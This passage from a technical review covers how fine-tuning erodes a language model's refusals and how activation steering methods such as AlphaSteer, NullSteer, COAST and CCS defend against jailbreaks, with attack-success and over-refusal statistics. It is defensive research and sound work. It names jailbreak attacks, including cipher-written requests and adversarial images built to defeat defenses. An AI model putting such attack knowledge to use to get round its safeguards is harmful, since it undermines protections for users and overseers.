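1. The Fisher information for refusals has a few large eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors span the sensitive directions.
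2. At the start, the gradient g of the new task has almost no component along these directions.
3. The curvature of the new task turns the gradient toward them. If K is the Hessian of the new loss, the vector Kg has a component along the sensitive directions, and its length after weighting by F^½ is at least γ.

The third condition matters because the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t the weights have moved by about −tg, which changes the gradient by about −tKg. Training follows the changed gradient, so the total movement is

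−tg + ½t²Kg + terms of order t³.

The second condition makes the first term nearly harmless. The second term has a weighted length of at least ½γt² along the sensitive directions, and the damage is half the square of that length, or about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

Suppose a harmless weight u and a sensitive weight v both start at 0, the new task's loss is −u − uv, and the damage to refusals is 50v². At the start, the slope along v is zero, so training moves only u. Once u is positive, raising v also lowers the new task's loss. After a short training time t, u ≈ t and v ≈ ½t². Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by 16, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

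The general proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law for a real network, because its quadratic formula for damage has an error of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. The law holds in the example because the damage there is exactly quadratic. Condition 2 also allows a small sensitive component at the start, and at very short times its effect exceeds that of the bending.

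The result also assumes training in infinitely small steps without an optimizer such as Adam, and it covers only a short, unspecified time. The simplest version assumes that the model's refusals match the intended behavior perfectly, although an appendix relaxes this. Whether real fine-tuning meets the third condition is unknown, because Springer and colleagues think checking it would take too much computation for language models.

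Their experiments test a simpler prediction. They compute an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the final weight change Δ and a compressed Fisher matrix for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated datasets that damage safety from ordinary ones, but it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had chosen because they damage safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make the original Fisher matrix less relevant. The experiments did not track damage over time, so they don't test the fourth-power law.

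Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and similar defenses are fundamentally insufficient, but their theorem describes training without any defense. The theorem does apply to methods that only check the starting direction, such as choosing training data whose gradients don't conflict with safety. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 low-conflict examples still raised attack success to 54.2%.

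By contrast, a projection applied at every step removes the v component each time, so v in the example stays at exactly 0 however the gradient changes direction. A quadratic penalty also acts throughout training. Adding 50v² to the new loss holds v to about 0.0019 at t = 0.2, which reduces the damage from 0.02 to about 0.0002.

The theorem doesn't capture this difference. All three conditions hold with or without the penalty, because it has zero slope at the starting point and doesn't penalize movement along u. Its effect first appears in the t³ term, which the theorem leaves out. In the example, that term is already as large as the t² term at t = 0.03.

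Springer and colleagues raise the possibility that fixed projections and penalties could fail if the sensitive directions change during training. Their mathematics doesn't prove this, because the rotation enters only as a correction that weakens the lower bound on damage. WSR-Tune chooses its directions once, before fine-tuning, and still cut attack success by two thirds in the main Llama-2 test.

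Updating the protection may still work better. A-GEM recomputes the safety gradient at every step and reached 0.9% after GSM8K, while EWC kept its original importances and reached 44.8%. But A-GEM also had stored safety examples, which it needs to recompute the gradient. A fairer test would give EWC the same examples and let it update its importances as the weights change.

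## Activation moments in steering (from 2025)

Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It can still damage behavior that was meant to stay the same. For example, steering a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones or fail at arithmetic. Since 2025, researchers have used second moments of activations to limit these side effects. These have worked well for deciding which prompts to steer, but hardly better than a uniform penalty for deciding how to change a given activation.

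### Adding a vector to every prompt

The usual method adds a fixed vector r to the activation h at one or more layers:

h ← h + λr,

where λ sets the strength. To find a vector for refusal, researchers run prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first.

The same vector then acts on every prompt. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to Llama-3.1 (8 billion weights), which then refused every disguised harmful request in their test. But it answered only 4.0% of a set of safe questions, down from 92.4%, and its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 81% to 65%. Gemma-2 (9 billion weights) fell from 79% to 0% on the same problems.

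The strength λ is also hard to choose. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, show that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so the same λ can be too weak in a late layer and too strong in an early one. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 6. Many current models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward block, which suggests that its direction matters more than its length. Vu and Nguyen therefore rotate activations instead of adding to them.

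### Erasing a concept with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) had already used activation statistics to limit side effects. It removes a concept, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the derivation is the fact-editing problem again. Let z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, let μ be the mean activation and Σ the covariance of the activations, and let c be the covariance between h and z. The vector c points along the difference between the two groups' means. The eraser replaces h with h + Δ(h − μ), which changes the covariance with z from c to c + Δc. Erasing the concept requires this to be zero, so Δc = −c. The average squared change in the activations is tr(ΔΣΔᵀ), and the cheapest solution is

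Δ = −c(Σ⁻¹c)ᵀ / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

This is ROME's formula for inserting a fact, with c as the key and −c as the wanted change. Σ is a true covariance here because the eraser preserves the mean activation and changes only deviations from it. The earlier proof that K-FAC's output factor G cancels also applies. *LEACE* accordingly finds that the same eraser is optimal however one weights the directions of the change.

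A common alternative, directional ablation, removes the whole component of h along the difference of means. Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1) and c points along (1, 1). For an activation that differs from the mean by (10, 0), ablation subtracts (5, 5) and LEACE subtracts only (0.1, 0.1). Both erase the concept, but the mean squared change over all activations is about 25 times larger with ablation.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee is limited, because even when the two groups' means are equal, a linear score can still rank examples with the concept above those without it more often than chance. The paper also describes SPLINCE, a successor that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of a useful task. If t is that covariance, this adds a second constraint, Δt = 0.

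### Steering only some prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the prompt:

h ← h + λΔh.

The matrix Δ should turn a harmful prompt's activation into the refusal vector r and a harmless prompt's activation into zero. Sheng and colleagues borrow AlphaEdit's null-space projector to do this:

1. Build the projector P as AlphaEdit does, but from activations at the last token of many harmless prompts. A setting p determines what percentage of the eigenvalues, starting with the smallest, to treat as zero.
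2. Collect activations from harmful prompts as the columns of H, and let every column of R equal r.
3. Choose Δ̃ to minimize ‖Δ̃PH − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖², and set Δ = Δ̃P.

The result is AlphaEdit's formula with harmful activations as the keys, the refusal vector as the wanted change, and no term for earlier edits.

Suppose harmless prompts have activations near (10, 0) and harmful ones near (10, 3). The projector blocks the first coordinate, so the map can use only the second. With a very small α, the map multiplies r by a third of that coordinate. It adds r to a harmful activation at (10, 3), nothing to a harmless one at (10, 0), and 0.1r to a harmless one at (10, 0.3). Without the projector, the smallest map that turns (10, 3) into r would add 0.92r to the harmless activation (10, 0).

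The table shows how often three models refused requests disguised by seven known attack methods, and what happened to harmless prompts.

| Model and method | Attacks refused | Safe questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
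| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept almost all of the fixed vector's protection with little loss of performance on harmless prompts. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of requests written in cipher. Another method, CAST, adds the vector only when an activation resembles those of harmful prompts. It scored 0% on GSM8K with all three models, apparently because it misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests.

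The fixed vector doesn't depend on the prompt, so the table can't separate the benefit of the projector from the benefit of learning a map. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. Attackers can alter an image so that these models answer harmful requests. On MiniGPT-4, the strongest altered images succeeded 53.6% of the time without a defense, 9.1% with an earlier steering method called ASTRA and 7.3% with the new method, NullSteer. When attackers designed images to defeat the defense, their success rate at one attack strength fell only from 49.1% to 19.3%. With NullSteer, scores on an image-understanding benchmark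 rose from 19.4 to 21.1 on MiniGPT-4, fell from 32.6 to 31.2 on LLaVA and barely changed on Qwen2-VL.

NullSteer also adds the term β‖Δ̃PH − V‖² to its objective, intended to suppress harmful directions V. Zhu and colleagues estimate these directions from how activations change when they mask the most influential parts of an image. As written, the term makes the added vector resemble V instead of opposing it. Including it lowered attack success from 8.4% to 7.3%, and the reason for this small gain is unclear.

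The projector's role in NullSteer is uncertain too. The benefit to harmless inputs leveled off when the projector was built from about 8 harmless activations. An exact null-space projector built from 8 vectors would block at most 8 directions out of thousands, so it would be close to the identity. As in fact editing, such a projector may still block the right few directions, or something else may be protecting harmless inputs, possibly the uniform penalty on Δ̃P, which keeps the map small.

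### The cheapest change to one activation

AlphaSteer selects which prompts to steer but still moves their activations along r. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method that addresses how best to change a single activation once the amount of steering is fixed.

They assume that a model represents each feature of a text as a direction f, and that fᵀh measures how strongly an activation expresses it. Replacing h with x changes this by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the squared change over all the features that should stay the same gives the cost

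(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = average of ffᵀ.

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues use the second moment of its activations instead. They estimate it from 100,000 tokens of C4, a collection of web text, after scaling every activation to length 1.

The steering target is a unit vector d. COAST minimizes the cost subject to dᵀx = α, which fixes the alignment with the target, and ‖x‖ = 1, which preserves the length. The points that satisfy both conditions form a smaller sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe. The search stays on that sphere:

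1. Scale h to length 1 and rotate it toward d until the alignment is α. Stopping here gives an existing method called Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation.
2. Compute the slope of the cost, 2Σ(x − h), and remove its components along x and d. Small moves along the remainder change neither the length nor the alignment.
3. Move downhill along a circular arc in that direction, and repeat from step 2.
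4. Restore the original length.

Without the length condition, the formula for one demand returns. Write Δ = x − h and b = α − dᵀh. The problem is then to minimize ΔᵀΣΔ subject to dᵀΔ = b, and the solution is

Δ = bΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

With the length condition, Lagrange multipliers give x = (Σ + νI)⁻¹(Σh − κd), where ν and κ are the values that meet the two conditions. Setting ν to zero gives h − κΣ⁻¹d, which is the same formula.

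An example shows how Σ affects the answer. Let h = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6, and let Σ have ones on its diagonal and an entry of 0.9 linking the first and third coordinates. Raising the first coordinate then disturbs features that combine it with the third, and lowering the third can offset this.

| Method | Steered activation | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slerp | (0.6, 0.80, 0) | 1 | 0.40 |
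| COAST, one step | (0.6, 0.78, −0.17) | 1 | 0.25 |
| COAST, fully solved | (0.6, 0.70, −0.38) | 1 | 0.18 |
| One-demand formula | (0.6, 1.00, −0.54) | 1.29 | 0.07 |

If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the penalty is uniform and Slerp is optimal. Slerp is therefore the right baseline for testing the weights.

### COAST and its unweighted counterpart

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models along a direction related to refusal. They measured how often the steering had its intended effect and how accurate the models were on six general benchmarks, then averaged both measures over a range of steering strengths.

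| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The weighting made almost no difference. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.33 points, and steering success by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The only consistent sign of a benefit was on GSM8K, where COAST led on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

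COAST had larger advantages over other methods, with steering success up to 30% higher than Angular Steering's and accuracy up to 20% higher than vector addition's at the same success rate. Since Slerp did nearly as well as COAST, the weighting can't explain most of these gains. Preserving the length may explain some of them, at least those over vector addition.

COAST and Slerp also set a different target for each token, which may have helped. They multiply α by the size of the token's current alignment with d, so a token with an alignment of 0.1 ends up between −0.1 and 0.1. Tokens that are barely aligned with d therefore hardly change, which leaves little damage for a better Σ to prevent.

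A full solution may also do better than the tests suggest, because COAST took only one downhill step. In the three-coordinate example, one step with the published settings achieves two thirds of the possible reduction in the penalty. In a real layer, it could achieve much less. Nguyen and colleagues divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue and use a step size of 0.3, so along a direction with 1% of the largest eigenvalue, the raw step reverses only 0.6% of the change. If a few directions dominate Σ, the result will stay close to Slerp. Solving the problem fully on the same prompts would show whether the weights or the single step limited COAST's results.

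Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the cost rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the points they compare differ in steering strength, and stronger steering naturally raises the cost and lowers accuracy. A uniform measure such as ‖x − h‖² might correlate just as well, so the result doesn't show that Σ weights the directions correctly.

### Cleaning the steering vector

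Second moments can also improve the target direction. If most of the examples used to find a vector for "cheerful" are about holidays, the vector will partly mean "holiday". *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) presents Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which removes this contamination.

They collect activations for several concepts and measure everything from the average of the concepts' means. Let δ be the target concept's mean, S its second moment around that common center, and S̄ the average second moment of the other concepts. CCS keeps the top k eigenvectors of

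S − rS̄,

where the number r (not the refusal vector) sets how strongly to avoid directions that the other concepts use. It then projects δ onto them to get the steering vector. Suppose δ = (1, 1), S has 4 on both diagonal entries and S̄ has 9 and 1, with no other entries that matter. With r = 1, the differences are −5 and 3. Keeping one direction therefore changes the vector from (1, 1) to (0, 1) and removes the coordinate that the other concepts share.

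In a direct test, Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts and drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. This lowered the score of the unprojected vector from 0.565 to 0.306 on AxBench, which rates steered text for the concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2. CCS scored 0.543 on the same skewed data, close to the 0.583 from deleting the known topic direction. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.85 without the projection and 0.07 with it.

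CCS also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of behavior. On Gemma-2, it scored 0.84 on AxBench, above a plain difference of means (0.48) but below asking for the concept in the prompt (1.03). The projection alone raised the difference-of-means score by 0.28 to 0.36 points across the three models. This is much stronger evidence that second moments can help than COAST provides.

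Part of the gain comes from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With one setting for all concepts, the AxBench score on Llama-3.1 was 0.61 instead of 0.78, though CCS still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. CCS uses second moments from labeled concepts to identify what to leave out of the vector, whereas COAST's come from ordinary text and are meant to measure damage.

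### Inputs in editing and readouts in steering

In editing, the second moment C of a layer's inputs gives the exact average squared change in the layer's output, because the weight change multiplies those inputs. LEACE and AlphaSteer also multiply activations by a matrix, so the same reasoning applies to them. If AlphaSteer adds exactly zero to a harmless activation, everything later in the model also stays the same, regardless of how later layers use that activation.

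COAST adds a vector Δ to the activation directly. A later layer that computes wᵀh now gets a result that differs by wᵀΔ, whatever h was. Averaged over many such readouts w, the squared difference is

Δᵀ(average of wwᵀ)Δ.

The correct matrix is therefore the second moment of the readouts, and the second moment of the activations is only a proxy for it. COAST's cost has the right form as originally defined, with an average over features f. Substituting activations for readouts makes the cost measure how strongly ordinary text activates a direction, rather than how much the model's output depends on that direction. Hossain and colleagues' penalty for guard models made the same substitution.

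The two can differ a lot. Suppose C = diag(100, 1), but later layers depend mostly on the second coordinate, so the readouts have second moment diag(0.01, 1). The true penalty on a change is the one weighted by the readouts' second moment. If we want to raise the sum of the coordinates by 1, minimizing a penalty based on C gives the change (0.01, 0.99), which has a true penalty of 0.98. Minimizing the uniform penalty gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a true penalty of 0.25. The best change is (0.99, 0.01), which has a true penalty of 0.01.

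The mean also plays a different role in steering than in editing, where it belongs in C. If a coordinate always has the value 3, we can't infer from that how much a change of 0.1 would matter, but Σ still penalizes the change heavily.

A more direct measure uses g, the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to the activation. The second moment of g is K-FAC's output factor G, and for a small Δ the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs is about ½ΔᵀGΔ. Steering therefore needs G, which cancels in exact fact editing, and the input factor A, which is essential in editing, is an approximation here. If the same vector is added at every token, g must be the sum of the gradients at all those tokens, since their effects combine. An equivalent calculation uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later outputs with respect to the activation.

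Related work already uses such gradients. *IMPACT* (2025), a method for compressing language models, multiplies each entry of the activation covariance by an importance computed from gradients. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use curvature to choose the examples that define a steering target. They score each example by how much training on it would strengthen the concept, using the inverse of a K-FAC-like matrix to discount weight changes likely to disturb other predictions. Examples with higher scores count for more in the target.

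Dixon and colleagues report that their method steers toxicity, truthfulness and mentions of chosen objects better than earlier methods of the same type, while largely preserving general abilities. But the method uses the curvature only to choose examples, not to penalize the change in activations, so the result doesn't test G as a replacement for Σ. Comparing the two matrices would require the same steering vector, the same strength and a full solution with each.

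### Cheap directions and unusual activations

A penalty based on Σ favors directions along which ordinary text rarely produces large activations. Few such activations occurred during training, so the model may respond to them unpredictably. Xenos and colleagues note that strong steering can push activations away from their natural distribution and make the generated text worse.

One could instead penalize unusual activations, which calls for the opposite weighting. The standard measure of how unusual a change Δ is, relative to typical variation, is ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ, where C is the covariance of the activations. The next table uses C = diag(100, 1) and a mean of zero, so activations typically have a size of about 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The steering must raise the sum of the two coordinates by 10.

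| Penalty matrix | Change | Change relative to typical size |
|---|---|---|
| C | (0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 and 9.9 |
| Identity | (5, 5) | 0.5 and 5 |
| C⁻¹ | (9.9, 0.1) | 0.99 and 0.1 |

The penalty based on C pushes the second coordinate to almost ten times its usual size. The penalty based on C⁻¹ keeps both coordinates within their normal range but may disturb features the model uses all the time. The uniform penalty lies between the two, which may be one reason it is hard to outperform.

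Using G would not settle the matter, because G measures the slope of the model's response only for small changes, and a direction that is harmless at first can become harmful farther out. COAST's length condition limits the total movement but still allows an unusual direction. Its experiments provide little evidence about the objection, since the single step and small targets kept the activations close to Slerp's.

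In AlphaSteer, by contrast, the map adds the ordinary refusal vector, and the amount depends on the activation's component along directions that the sampled harmless prompts seldom use. An unfamiliar harmless prompt, perhaps in another language or full of program code, may also have a large component along these directions. In the earlier example, a harmless prompt at (10, 3) would receive the full refusal vector. The protection therefore depends on how well the sampled prompts cover the harmless requests that users make.
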